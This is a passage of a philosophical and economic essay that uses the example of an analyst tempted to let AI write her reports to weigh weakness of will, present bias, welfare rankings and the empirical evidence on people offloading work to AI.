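Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, suggests a way to tell a settled judgement from one that temptation has changed. Some desires colour a person's judgement only while she has them. By contrast, even when people are full, they think it worthwhile to eat when hungry. So it helps to ask the analyst on Sunday what she ought to do if she is exhausted on Thursday. If she says she should hand the report over, she holds Thursday's judgement when rested too. If she says she should write it anyway, and says the same on Friday,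 temptation probably changed her mind on Thursday.

Holton's remedy is to leave the question closed. He cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could ring a bell to get one cookie at once or wait for an adult and get two. Children who could see the reward did much worse, even when they saw the two cookies they would get for waiting. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang or tried to nap, and occasionally reminded themselves of what they were waiting for. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies made the others reconsider. Later research found only a weak link between waiting and success in adult life, but Holton's point is about what helped the children wait.

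A tempted person may not be able to keep the question closed. In his book, Holton describes a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and one not to let the first be deflected. Liberman argues that temptation weakens both. A reason to spend the weekend in New York is an equally strong reason to buy the plane ticket. Similarly, if a rational person can hand the report over only by reconsidering her plan, whatever tempts her to hand it over also tempts her to reconsider. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire to keep to the plan, which she thinks this kind of temptation can't undermine as easily.

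Some shifts in judgement are also well founded. Rioux (2022), in *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*, describes Liam, who resolves not to drink at a friend's wedding because he is running a marathon two days later. At the wedding he realises how good it would be to celebrate with his friends and concludes that he should drink. Rioux argues that even if this conclusion is sound given everything he can now see, Liam should keep his resolution, because he knows that committed runners often judge badly at parties before a race and regret it later.

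She compares him with Julia, who takes a drug that is very likely to impair her arithmetic and then works out that she owes a friend $60. The drug has no effect, and her answer is correct. But Julia can't tell whether the drug has affected her, so she shouldn't rely on the answer.

If the analyst has often changed her mind on Thursday and usually regretted it on Friday, she has the same kind of evidence against her Thursday judgement. But Rioux's argument favours whichever judgement has proved more reliable, whether or not it was the reflective one. If she was usually glad on Friday that she had handed the report over, and regretted the evenings she spent writing, her record is evidence against her Sunday judgement.

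Hinchman (2009), in *Receptivity and the Will*, points out that people who reopen every decision never act. He describes someone in the first week of a diet whose mother-in-law has baked a cherry pie. The dieter may wonder whether she foresaw this dinner when she planned the diet, and whether to trust her earlier self now. Hinchman thinks a rational dieter follows her earlier judgement without weighing it again, while staying alert to signs that she made it badly. On his view, the akratic person distrusts her own judgement enough to act against it but never reconsiders it.

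### Handing over the thinking

Staying alert in this way requires some ability to notice one's own excuses. *The Last Temptation of Claude*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds AI builders, argues that handing tasks to AI can weaken this ability. The essay distinguishes two kinds of akrasia. In the clear-eyed kind, a smoker thinks "I shouldn't smoke" as she lights up. In the means-end kind, she still believes she should be healthy but tells herself that one cigarette won't hurt, so she doesn't see this one as a lapse. People who hand their writing to an AI system make similar excuses, telling themselves that it is just a tool, that the core ideas are theirs, or that they will review the draft anyway.

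The essay then argues that AI is a special case because a person who asks it for a draft before deciding what she thinks hands over the deliberation as well as the typing. She would also need that deliberation to see through her excuses. The essay therefore calls AI a "meta-temptation", which removes the conditions under which people face ordinary temptation.

One reply is that many people review and rewrite the drafts they get. According to the essay, reviewing a draft means evaluating it, whereas writing from a blank page can bring up alternatives that aren't in the draft. Even someone turning down an invitation may find out what she means by trying different words. People who edit may also be tempted to do less than they intended, revising a draft they meant to rewrite or skimming one they meant to edit.

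The argument is much weaker for tasks that need little deliberation. It applies to the conclusions of the analyst's report, for example, but hardly at all to its reference list. Someone who converts 300 dates to another format or adds up her receipts isn't forming a view, so she loses no practice in deliberating if software does it, and she may gain an hour for work that needs thought.

The essay anticipates this by warning that people start by handing over emails and gradually move on to memos, proposals and arguments. It gives no data to support this prediction. A user who hands over reference lists for years and still writes her own conclusions would be a counterexample.

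Even if a person hands over the conclusions of her reports, she doesn't necessarily get worse at noticing her own excuses. Working out what a client should do is different from noticing that one is making excuses, and she may still get plenty of practice at noticing them in the rest of her life. She can also think about them on Sunday, when she isn't trying to avoid writing a report.

The diagnosis of akrasia is doubtful as well. According to the essay, an akratic person knows, at the time or shortly afterwards, that she has failed by her own standard. Yet in the same essay, the means-end akratic, whose AI tool makes her excuses feel reasonable, doesn't know that she is falling short. If she never finds out, she isn't akratic by the essay's own test. Temptation may have changed her judgement, or she may be right that the tool was only helping. We would need further evidence to tell which,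 such as whether she later regrets using it.

### Why a higher-order desire should win

The most influential objection to Frankfurt's theory is that it doesn't explain why a desire about desires should have any special authority. Watson points out that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. If the analyst wants to be rid of the report, wants to write it, and wants to want to write it, she has three desires, and nothing yet shows why the last should settle the conflict. She might not even care whether it wins, which would make her a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire could back it up, but then that desire's authority would need explaining too, and so on without end.

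Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson thinks that merely refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. If the commitment is what matters, the higher-order desires add nothing to the explanation.

Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good about doing so. A person's values are roughly the aims and principles that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. In Watson's view, people usually first ask what is worth doing, and only then decide which of their desires should move them. On Sunday the analyst asks whether writing the report is worth an afternoon. She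 concludes that it is, so she wants to act on her desire to write it.

Her judgement has more authority than a bare second-order desire because it rests on reasons she is prepared to defend. Other people can also question those reasons. If she wants the skill only to win a promotion, and the firm has stopped promoting people for it, her judgement has lost its support, however firmly she holds it.

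Frankfurt tried several more answers. One, which Holton (2009) explains in the lecture notes *Identification*, compares taking sides with checking a sum. At some point a person decides she has checked enough, because she expects further checks to give the same answer. Similarly, she can decide to embrace one desire and reject its rival. Holton objects that her decisions may be inconsistent. She could side with her career over her free time, her free time over her savings, and her savings over her career.

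Frankfurt came to think that nobody can end this kind of ambivalence by an act of will. His later work emphasizes wholeheartedness instead. A person is wholehearted when she has no conflict, at any level, over what moves her. This stops the regress, since she has no conflict for a higher desire to settle. However, Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, doubts how far any of these additions succeed. The consultant is wholehearted about handing over his reports, and nobody doubted what he wanted. An analyst who half wants to write her own reports, and half suspects that this is vanity, has no wholehearted verdict for anyone to trust, and she may never reach one by reflecting.

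### Where the endorsement came from

A person can also be wholehearted because someone else made her that way. Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that Frankfurt's later account fails because it depends on a person's attitudes toward her own desires, and other people can shape those attitudes.

Frankfurt thinks people make a trait their own by taking responsibility for it now, however they came to have it. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he imagines that someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. He thinks that person and the addict may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light.

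Suppose a software company's advertising convinces the consultant that writing his own reports is outdated, and he comes to love handing them over. On Frankfurt's account, he is as willing a user as any other, although the company may share the responsibility. A company could therefore turn unwilling customers into willing ones by changing only how they feel about what they do.

Customers may also do this to themselves. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that a person whose conduct conflicts with her second-order volitions can change the volitions instead of the conduct, and that people change their view of themselves quite readily to escape such conflicts. After a winter of handing over her reports, the analyst might decide that she was never really a writer.

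Watson has a better answer for endorsements that come from upbringing or guilt. His example is a man raised to believe that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from the thought of it and feels guilty, although he sees no reason to stay married. Watson doesn't count this aversion as one of the man's values, even if the man would express it by calling divorce wicked. Similarly, if the analyst plans to write the report only because she would feel lazy otherwise, and in a cool moment she can't say what would be wrong with not writing it, Watson would not count the plan among her values.

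But upbringing also shapes what people are prepared to defend. Railton's fully informed adviser would know where the analyst's wish came from, and people would give up some wishes if they knew their source. The consultant might lose his enthusiasm if he learned that the company had designed its advertising to make him ashamed of writing. People would keep other wishes. Those who know which teacher made them love music usually go on loving it. Everyone learned their values from somewhere, so it seems unreasonable to demand more of a wish than that the person would keep it after learning its source.

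### When the considered judgement is the mistake

Nomy Arpaly's cases are harder to answer, because in them the person would do worse by following her considered judgement. Rioux describes the best known, which Arpaly takes from Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and believes he ought to turn Jim in. He refuses, and thinks he is doing wrong. Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia. Huck acts against his judgement, but he is responding to considerations that his judgement leaves out, so his act is more rational than the one he thinks he ought to perform.

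Convenience can produce a more ordinary case of the same kind. Suppose a bookkeeper sincerely believes, after calm reflection and without any doubt, that she ought to do everything by hand. At the end of each quarter she lets software add up the columns anyway. She makes fewer errors and gets home in time to put her children to bed, but then reproaches herself for being weak. In Frankfurt's terms, she is an unwilling user. If she really would defend doing everything by hand, Watson must agree that she acts against her values. Yet using the software seems sensible, and her principle seems mistaken.

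Anyone who gives in to temptation might like to think of herself as another Huck, so it matters why the bookkeeper uses the software. Suppose she uses it for columns of figures but writes letters of condolence by hand, and checks the totals herself when the software has been unreliable. Her behaviour then follows the reasons for and against handing over each task, even though her principle ignores them. If she would hand over the condolence letters just as readily, because the button is there and she is tired, it may be only luck that she does the sensible thing with the columns. The analyst, by contrast, has a good reason to write the report, knows what it is, and by Friday wishes she had acted on it.

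A defender of reflection can reply that the bookkeeper hasn't reflected well enough. Railton's adviser would know about the errors and the children's bedtime, and would presumably want her to use the software with a clear conscience. This reply handles the case, but it relies on the judgment of an imaginary, better-informed bookkeeper, and the actual one disagrees with that judgment both on Sunday and at the end of the quarter. Anyone who acts on it has to overrule what she sincerely says she believes, based on a guess about what she would say if she knew more.

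## The case for giving neither verdict final authority

Some economists and philosophers refuse to give either verdict final authority. Trusting Thursday's choice fails the analyst who wants the AI system switched off, but relying on reflection can mean overruling the bookkeeper.

### Options that win on both days

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking options only as far as a person's choices agree. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is a circumstance that may sway the choice but has no bearing on how good the result is, such as the day on which the person decides or the order of a list. *C*(*X*, *d*) is whatever she would choose there. An option *x* ranks above *y* on this condition:

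$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ that counts and contains both}$$

In words, *x* is better than *y* if she never picks *y* when she could have had *x*.

Suppose the analyst has a third option on top of the two she has been torn between. She could draft the report and then have the AI system criticise it, which takes slightly more effort and teaches her slightly more. With β at 0.6, as before, her scores are:

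| Option | Effort on the day | Later benefit | Score on Sunday | Score on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write it with no help | 5 | 8 | +1.80 | −0.20 |
| Draft it, then get criticism | 5.2 | 8.5 | +1.98 | −0.10 |
| Hand it over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The analyst prefers writing with no help to handing the writing over on Sunday but reverses that preference on Thursday, so the rule leaves those two options unranked. It ranks drafting with criticism above writing with no help because the analyst prefers it on both days. A friend could recommend the criticism without deciding which day's judgment to trust.

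If the criticism were good enough to raise the later benefit to 9, drafting would score +0.2 on Thursday and she would choose it over handing over as well. Drafting would then rank above both other options, and she could stop worrying about which of those two she really prefers.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that no rule can rank more pairs of options than *P\** without overruling some choice the person makes. Suppose a rule puts *x* above *y*, although she sometimes picks *y* when *x* is available. The rule implies that she could have done better on those occasions, so it overrules her. A rule that never overrules her can put *x* above *y* only if she never picks *y* when *x* is available, and *P\** already ranks all of those pairs.

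The ranking can't be circular either, however erratic she is. If *a* ranked above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, she couldn't pick any of them from a menu of all three, and she has to pick one.

The rule can also set bounds on what something is worth. Bernheim, who revised the framework in 2016, gives the example of a person whose lowest acceptable price for an object varies between $3 and $5, depending on how the question is put. The object is then worth between $3 and $5 to her. If the analyst would pay $8 on Sunday and $20 on Thursday to have software check her figures, a $5 subscription is a good buy by either valuation, but a $12 one is a good buy only by Thursday's, so the rule leaves that case unsettled.

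### Where the ranking runs out

The obvious complaint is that the rule doesn't tell the analyst whether to write the report or hand it over, which is what she wanted to know. In *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden called the advice to live with such ambiguity "rather unhelpful". The word "never" is also demanding. If she once sent off an unaided draft because she had a train to catch, and that occasion counts, the rule no longer ranks even criticism above no help. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) describes applied work in public finance that builds on the rule, but notes that such a strict requirement can leave options unranked.

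Bernheim and Rangel concede that the rule can leave large gaps when people have present bias and may decide in stages, a little each day. One plan ranks above another only if it wins even when its benefits are multiplied by β for every day of delay and the rival's later benefits are multiplied by β only once. With mild present bias (β = 0.95), and ignoring ordinary impatience, a benefit 60 days away keeps about 5% of its value in the first plan and 95% in the second. They conclude that the rule may settle cases of brief procrastination but not retirement saving. A writing skill that pays off over years is much closer to retirement saving.

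Asking her which of her choices she would rather go by can't settle the dispute, which is about whether distance from the effort helps or hurts her judgement. She would have to answer before Thursday, and so from that same distance.

Bernheim and Rangel's main reply is that some choices shouldn't count. If a person misunderstood her options, her choice is weak evidence of which one she prefers. Their example is the American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of a bus. We don't need a theory of his true preferences to justify pulling him back. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake when the person's picture of her options conflicts with information she has and she would choose differently if she saw them correctly.

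On this account, regret alone is not enough to exclude a choice. If the analyst says on Friday, "I wish I had written it," she may just see things differently afterwards, and Bernheim sees no reason to favour the later view over the earlier one. But if she says, "I forgot that I would have to check every figure, and I'd have written it myself if I had remembered," she has identified an error, and Thursday's choice is excluded. Sunday's choice can be excluded for the same reason, if she forgot when planning that the report was forty pages long.

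Bernheim describes an experiment he ran with Ambuehl and Lusardi that shows how to do this with evidence. They offered people pairs of investments with the same payoff, such as $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days and a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. Someone who offers different prices for the two, and then fails a test on compound interest, has probably misread the first, so only the price for the second counts. The researchers then gave some participants a lesson that taught them a good deal about compound interest. It moved their offers in the right direction on average, but their choices were no better overall, because they had responded to the lesson's motivational passages and raised their offers indiscriminately. A talk on the value of practice might similarly inspire the analyst's colleagues to do tasks by hand indiscriminately, including typing their reference lists.

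So the reply handles miscalibration well but temptation badly, because an analyst who knows on both days what the report involves and still switches has made no error of this kind. Bernheim and Rangel exclude some choices by addicts, citing evidence that drugs disrupt the brain system that forecasts rewards. But Bernheim warns against extending that argument to every case in which people change their minds as a reward approaches, since the evidence is specific to addictive substances.

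The rule has another blind spot, because it assumes that the analyst cares only about what she ends up with and not about the choosing itself. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, drops that assumption. The score for choosing *x* from a menu *A* is

$$V(x,A) = v(x) - v(r(A))$$

where *v* ranks the options by the person's ideals and *r*(*A*) is the option on the menu that she measures herself against. Put writing the report at 3 and handing it over at 0. If she measures herself against the worst option, writing scores 3 while the AI system is on and 0 when it is off, because then she has resisted nothing. If she measures herself against the best option, writing scores 0 either way, and handing over scores −3. Switching off the system would rob the first analyst of some pride and spare the second some possible guilt, yet both may write every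 report. Ji cites a 2024 result by Bernheim and colleagues that choices alone can't identify such feelings, so that a planner would also need to ask people how they feel.

### Terms that both days could accept

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks people settle many of these conflicts themselves, through something like negotiation. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he describes a person as a series of selves, each in charge for a while, who have to bargain with each other because they share one life. He argues that rewards lose value steeply at first and more slowly as the delay grows. In the simplest version, a reward *A* at a delay *D* is worth *A* ÷ (1 + *kD*) now, where a larger *k* means steeper discounting.

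Suppose handing over a report is worth 6 to the analyst immediately, writing it is worth 10 a week later, and *k* is 1 per week. If she considers only this Thursday, she compares 6 with 10 ÷ 2 = 5 and hands the report over. But suppose she thinks she will make the same choice on the next three Thursdays as she makes today. Handing over all four reports is worth 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 12.5, and writing all four is worth 10 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 12.8, so she writes. Her choice changes only because she now sees today's report as a precedent, since her tastes are the same as before.

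A precedent works only if she can tell when she has broken it. She can easily check whether she has kept the rule "I write my own reports", but adding "when the practice is worth it" would let her find a new excuse every week. The planning self therefore tends to prefer rules stricter than her reasons justify. She may spend an evening on a report that no client will open, because an exception would weaken her faith in the rule. After a single lapse, she may decide that the whole effort is hopeless. Ainslie counts this rigidity among the drawbacks of willpower.

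Bernheim has a similar worry about economists who always side with the long-run view. He points out that few people on their deathbeds wish they had worked more, and he wonders whether these economists are just successful workaholics who want everyone else to be like them.

Negotiation is a loose description, since Sunday's analyst isn't around on Thursday to punish anyone for breaking the deal. The arithmetic depends only on her predicting her own conduct. This picture also suggests that a good rule would be as easy to check as the strict one but give up less. "I write the conclusions, and the machine can write the rest" might work. The analyst would keep most of the practice and save most of her Thursday afternoon.

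### When the tool changes the person

The analyst wants much the same things on Sunday and on Thursday, four days later. Over several years, what a person wants can change much more. Suppose a newcomer dislikes the idea of letting an AI system write her letters, and joins a firm where everyone does it. Five years later, she finds the idea of writing her own letters quaint and says she has no regrets.

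Her approval is poor evidence that the change was good for her. If she had joined a firm where people wrote their own letters, she might by now be just as pleased with that. When people come to approve of whichever path they take, their approval doesn't show which path is better. The newcomer's dislike shouldn't settle the question either, because her tastes also came from what she was used to. Both women may be fully informed about what the tool does, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave the two lives unranked.

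In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), the philosopher Agnes Callard offers one way to tell such changes apart. A change is a person's own work if she makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons. Someone who exercises a little less each day without noticing has not changed himself. By that test, it matters whether the newcomer came to think that letters don't need her personal attention or just drifted. If she drifted, her present taste isn't worthless, but she can't claim to have reached it by learning something.

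### Working towards a value one does not yet have

Callard also separates two ways of changing oneself. In self-cultivation, a person serves a value she already has. Callard gave up vegetarianism while visiting family in Hungary, because refusing their food conflicted with her commitment to being a good guest. She knew beforehand what she would gain. In aspiration, a person tries to acquire a value she doesn't yet have. When Callard began graduate work in Classics, she could have said only that she wanted "a fulfilling life". She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She began to see why the texts mattered only through doing this work.

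An aspirant can't appeal to her own endorsement, because she can endorse only from the values she already has. Callard (2018) points out in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that a person who concludes that she ought to value something has changed her opinion of herself but doesn't yet value it. Nor can she derive the new value from her old ones. If it follows from them, it isn't new, and if it doesn't, she seems to have no reason to pursue it. Callard responds by reversing the usual order of authority. The aspirant takes her standard from the person she is trying to become, and tries to understand that person better as she goes. *Proleptic Reasons* calls reasons of this kind "proleptic", meaning that someone acts on them while knowing that she can't yet fully appreciate what she is after.

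A student of Latin could have an AI system translate Thursday's page of Livy. If she needs Latin only to read the inscriptions in her research, she is cultivating herself, and she can work out how much Latin that takes and leave the rest to the AI. If she hopes to find out what people love in Livy, neither her boredom on Thursday nor her resolve on Sunday is much evidence of whether the page is worth translating, because she hasn't found out yet. Translating is how she would find out, so handing over the page loses her some of that chance as well as some practice.

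Callard expects aspirants to have help. She says parents, teachers and lovers "assist, rather than substitute for" the aspirant's own activity. By that standard, the student could ask an AI system to explain a construction she hasn't worked out after twenty minutes, but not to supply the translation before she has tried.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants have no desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. Many students enjoy a line of Livy now and then, which gives them an ordinary reason to continue. The objection is a useful warning for those who don't, because a student who has felt no enjoyment after two years may be aspiring or may be conforming to somebody else's idea of an educated person.

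A harder problem is that Callard assumes the changes she discusses are for the better. The student could also become someone who reads all of Livy in translation, knows far more Roman history than her classmates and never misses the Latin. Callard explains how a person can rationally work towards a self she doesn't yet understand, but the student still has to decide which self to work towards.

### Choosing on behalf of several selves

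Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) takes up that decision directly. He proposes that a person whose values will change should score each possible future by a weighted average of how the selves in it would value it, including the one who is choosing now:

$$V(\text{future}) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(\text{future})$$

The weights *w* add up to 1, and past selves can have some weight too. No self has a veto, and the weighting still gives an answer when two selves disagree, which Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not do.

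Suppose the student now rates a future of practising at 2 and a future of handing the work over at 6. If she practises, her later self will rate her life at 9. If she hands the work over, she will become a different later self, who will rate her life at 7. With equal weights, practising scores 5.5 and handing over scores 6.5. If the later self gets three quarters of the weight, practising scores 7.25 and handing over scores 6.75. Practising scores higher whenever the later self gets more than two thirds of the weight.

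So the answer depends on how much the student should care about someone she hasn't become, and Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom in setting the weights. A 20-year-old might give the later self a lot of weight, since that self may have fifty years to live with the result. Computing the sum also requires scoring all these selves on a single scale, although one person's 9 may be another's 7 and the student has not yet been either of her later selves. And contentment raises the total whatever its source, even if a company's advertising produced it.

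For the student, much depends on the 9, the number she is least able to estimate. She can improve her estimate by translating unaided for a term, and she could still hand the work over afterwards, with a better idea of what she was giving up. But people often come to prize what they have suffered for, so she may finish the term overrating Latin. She also has too few terms to try every skill worth trying, so she has reason to keep such trials for the few pursuits in which she has already glimpsed something she wants.

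## Whether people hand over more than they planned and later disown it

To find out how often real people act like the analyst, a researcher would need to know what each person planned, what she chose when the task was due, and what she thought of the choice afterwards. Experimenters have mostly measured one or two of these. Their results suggest that people use AI on small tasks somewhat more than they say they want to, but provide much less evidence about whether people later disown that choice.

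### More help than people said they wanted

The closest comparison for AI comes from Yu and colleagues, who ran three studies with 2,691 participants in total. They measured how much time a chatbot saved on 24 small tasks and asked one group whether they would prefer to do each task on their own or with the help of an AI model. In another group, 498 people each did four of the tasks, with a chatbot just below the answer box that they could use or ignore.

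| Tasks | Preferred AI when asked | Used AI when doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Easier versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

On five of the tasks, about 2% of the first group wanted AI, but 21% to 54% of the second group used it. More than half of the second group asked it for another word for "enjoy", and about a fifth asked what day is two days after Monday.

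One group stated their preferences and another did the tasks, so these figures don't show that any one person broke a plan. Yu and colleagues kept the groups separate because someone who has just said she would add two numbers herself may do so only to stay consistent. Both groups came from samples meant to represent American adults, so comparing their averages is reasonable.

The averages may still exaggerate the difference. The question was about what people would prefer, which is not always what they expect to do. Some may also have been embarrassed to say they wanted help with 27 + 56. One participant in the third study wrote that using AI felt like cheating.

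The researchers also counted a task as AI use if the participant typed even one prompt. Some people did this to check an answer they already had, or out of curiosity. One person who had to name an Olympic medallist had already thought of Simone Biles and asked the chatbot whether she was one. The 14-point gap therefore probably overstates how much more people hand over than they would like.

### Why they used the chatbot anyway

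People in the first group expected AI to save far more time than it did. Anyone who expects to save that much time has a reason to ask a chatbot to do a sum, even if she feels no temptation.

But overestimating the time AI saves can't by itself explain why the second group used it more than the first group wanted to. The first group made that mistake, believing AI was much faster, and still preferred to do two thirds of the tasks themselves, so something else must have made the second group use it more.

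Using a chatbot may lead people to use it more. In the third study, some of the 592 participants first had to do two tasks with AI, others had to do two tasks alone, and a control group only filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with or without AI, as they chose. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The control group used AI about as often as those who had started alone, so starting with AI raised later use, but starting alone did not lower it.

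Starting with AI also made people less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although they were, by about seven seconds. People's misjudgment of speed may therefore grow as they work. A participant who opened the chatbot for her first task might have come away with a worse idea of its speed and so opened it again for the second. That could explain part of the 14-point gap without any temptation. Inertia could also explain part of it, since the tasks were all in one session. One participant explained that they were "already using the chatbot".

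The chatbot also made the tasks feel easier. When the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without it, average effort on a seven-point scale was 1.74 with AI and 2.36 without. People had expected effort to drop, but by more than it did. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same drop in a study of 1,237 people, although AI saved no time overall. When people could choose, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, but they may have asked for help mainly with tasks they found hard.

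Present bias would make people overvalue an immediate saving of effort, but saving effort is also a good reason to use a chatbot for someone who doesn't want to practise arithmetic. Presumably few participants thought they ought to name a medallist without help, so most of this use was probably not against their better judgment.

People can be miscalibrated in another way when decisions are larger. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, found that people expect an AI system's choices in problems about risk, delay and generosity to be closer to human choices, and to their own, than they are. In the paper's mathematical model, this error leads people to delegate too many decisions, again without any temptation.

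### Less work today, more next week

Having people make the same choice twice, once in advance and once on the day, helps measure how strongly immediate effort affects what they choose. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) did this with 102 people over seven weeks. The participants had two dull jobs, copying lines of blurry Greek letters by clicking on a screen and completing rows in Tetris. A single task took a little under a minute.

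In week 1, participants divided a set of tasks between week 2 and week 3. They divided the tasks again in week 2, on the day the first batch was due. Depending on the offer, each task they put off added between half a task and one and a half tasks to week 3. The researchers then picked one of these choices at random, and participants had to carry it out. Everyone who finished got $100 in week 7, so the timing of the work didn't affect pay.

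The researchers also made everyone do ten tasks of each job every week before choosing. Without this rule, participants might have planned a lot of work in week 1 only because they had forgotten how dull it was.

People assigned about 9% more work to the earlier date when they chose a week ahead than when they chose on that date. The same people showed almost no such change when they divided money between dates. With nine additional participants included, whose choices hardly varied, the estimated β is about 0.86 for effort and between 0.97 and 0.99 for money.

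A β of 0.86 is a mild present bias. The analyst's effort is 5 and her later benefit is 8, so with this β writing would score 0.86 × 8 − 5 = +1.88 on Thursday, and she would keep to her plan. On Sunday she plans to write any report with a benefit above 5, and on Thursday she would drop only those with a benefit below 5 ÷ 0.86, or about 5.8. Average present bias would therefore change her mind only about reports with a benefit between 5 and 5.8, where the practice was barely worth the effort. Some people have a much stronger bias than average, and they would abandon plans with larger benefits.

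The experiment may also understate the bias, because no single choice was certain to take effect. In a later experiment, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when workers knew that their choice would count, as the analyst does on Thursday.

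Optimism about free time could also produce the 9% shift. Someone who always expects next week to be quieter than it turns out to be will promise too much in advance and postpone on the day, even if she isn't tempted to give the present extra weight.

Participants' attitudes to their own postponing offer a little evidence here. From week 4, the researchers offered participants a higher chance that their earlier choice would be the one that counted. When this was free, 59% accepted, but participants were generally unwilling to pay for it. Those who accepted were mainly people who had shown present bias. They seem to have known that they would want to postpone, and to have preferred their earlier plan.

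### Limits that people set for themselves

People will pay for limits on their phone use. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a field experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could also use it to set daily time limits, and it blocked access once the time ran out. A new limit took effect the next day, so participants had to decide in advance, when they weren't in the middle of scrolling.

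The limits were optional and nobody was paid to use them, but 89% of the people who could use them did. Their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. The effect held steady over time, so people were probably not just trying out something new.

The researchers then used an economic model to estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This is about twice the reduction that the limits achieved, so the estimate depends on the model as well as on what people did. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

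In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39% during the payment period, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. Like the participants who started with AI in the chatbot study, these people were more likely to do what they had recently been doing, but here the effect lasted for weeks. *Digital Addiction* (2022), the original article on the experiment, adds that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Such people would not ask for enough limits.

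Results may be weaker elsewhere. The surveys led participants step by step through setting limits that matched the use they considered ideal, and most people who find a time limit in their phone's settings get no such guidance. The participants were also volunteers, but the estimated effect of self-control problems went up when the researchers adjusted it to match the American population.

Scrolling also differs from handing over a task because a person may have little to show for an hour on Instagram, while an analyst who uses an AI system has a finished report. She therefore has more reason than many phone users to be content with her choice, and even among phone users, about 42% did not want to change how much time they spent. So the 31% figure is no guide to how much AI use people would rather avoid.

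People who overuse something may still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, but estimates of a single platform's value to them run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Someone who wishes she used a chatbot less might still lose a great deal if she had to give it up.

### What a request for limits shows

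Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, found that people who want an option removed often don't expect to choose it. Participants earned money for a tedious attention task. During the task, they might have the chance to give up some of the money to read a sensational personal story by someone else in the room. Before starting, they ranked several arrangements, including having no access to the story, being free to choose, and getting the story for certain.

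A person who is sure she will give in has no reason to prefer a free choice to getting the story for certain, since she will read it either way. In the standard model of present bias, she ranks "no access" first and the other two options equally. Only 2.5% of participants ranked them this way. Between 23% and 36%, depending on how strictly one counts, ranked "no access" first, "free choice" second and "story for certain" last. They wanted the story out of reach even though they seemed to expect to resist it.

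Someone who will probably resist but might give in would also rank the options this way, so Toussaert also asked people to predict what they would do. Almost everyone with this ranking said they would resist, and only one of them read the story when they faced the choice, compared with more than 20% of the other participants.

This is the self-control cost in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory. Participants also did somewhat worse at the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting took some effort. An analyst of this kind might ask her firm to block its AI system on Thursdays even though she had never used it to write a report, and a study that counted only broken plans would miss her.

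People can also overestimate their own weakness. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2022) paid 409 Americans 50 cents for each line of Greek letters they copied correctly in one of two 15-minute rounds. During the second round, YouTube videos on subjects each person had picked played in pop-up windows and appeared below the task. Before that round, people could offer up to a dollar to have the videos removed, and about 40% offered something. The researchers left removal partly to chance, so 383 people still faced the videos, and each person's offer could be compared with the earnings they lost to the videos.

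When the researchers counted only lost earnings, 19% of people had offered too much and 48% too little. When they also counted how hard people had found it to ignore the videos, the figures fell to 17% and 24%. In total, people who offered too little lost nearly five times as much as people who offered too much.

These percentages are rough. Participants got better with practice, so the researchers used the average improvement of the 26 people whose videos were removed to estimate how well each person would have done in the second round without videos. Without this adjustment, the result reverses, with 29% offering too much and 16% too little. The method also counts people as having offered too little if their second round went badly for an unrelated reason.

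The evidence is clearer that people were pessimistic. On average they expected to lose more than one line because of the videos, but they actually lost about 0.2 of a line. Someone who asks for protection from a chatbot may be making the same mistake about herself.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

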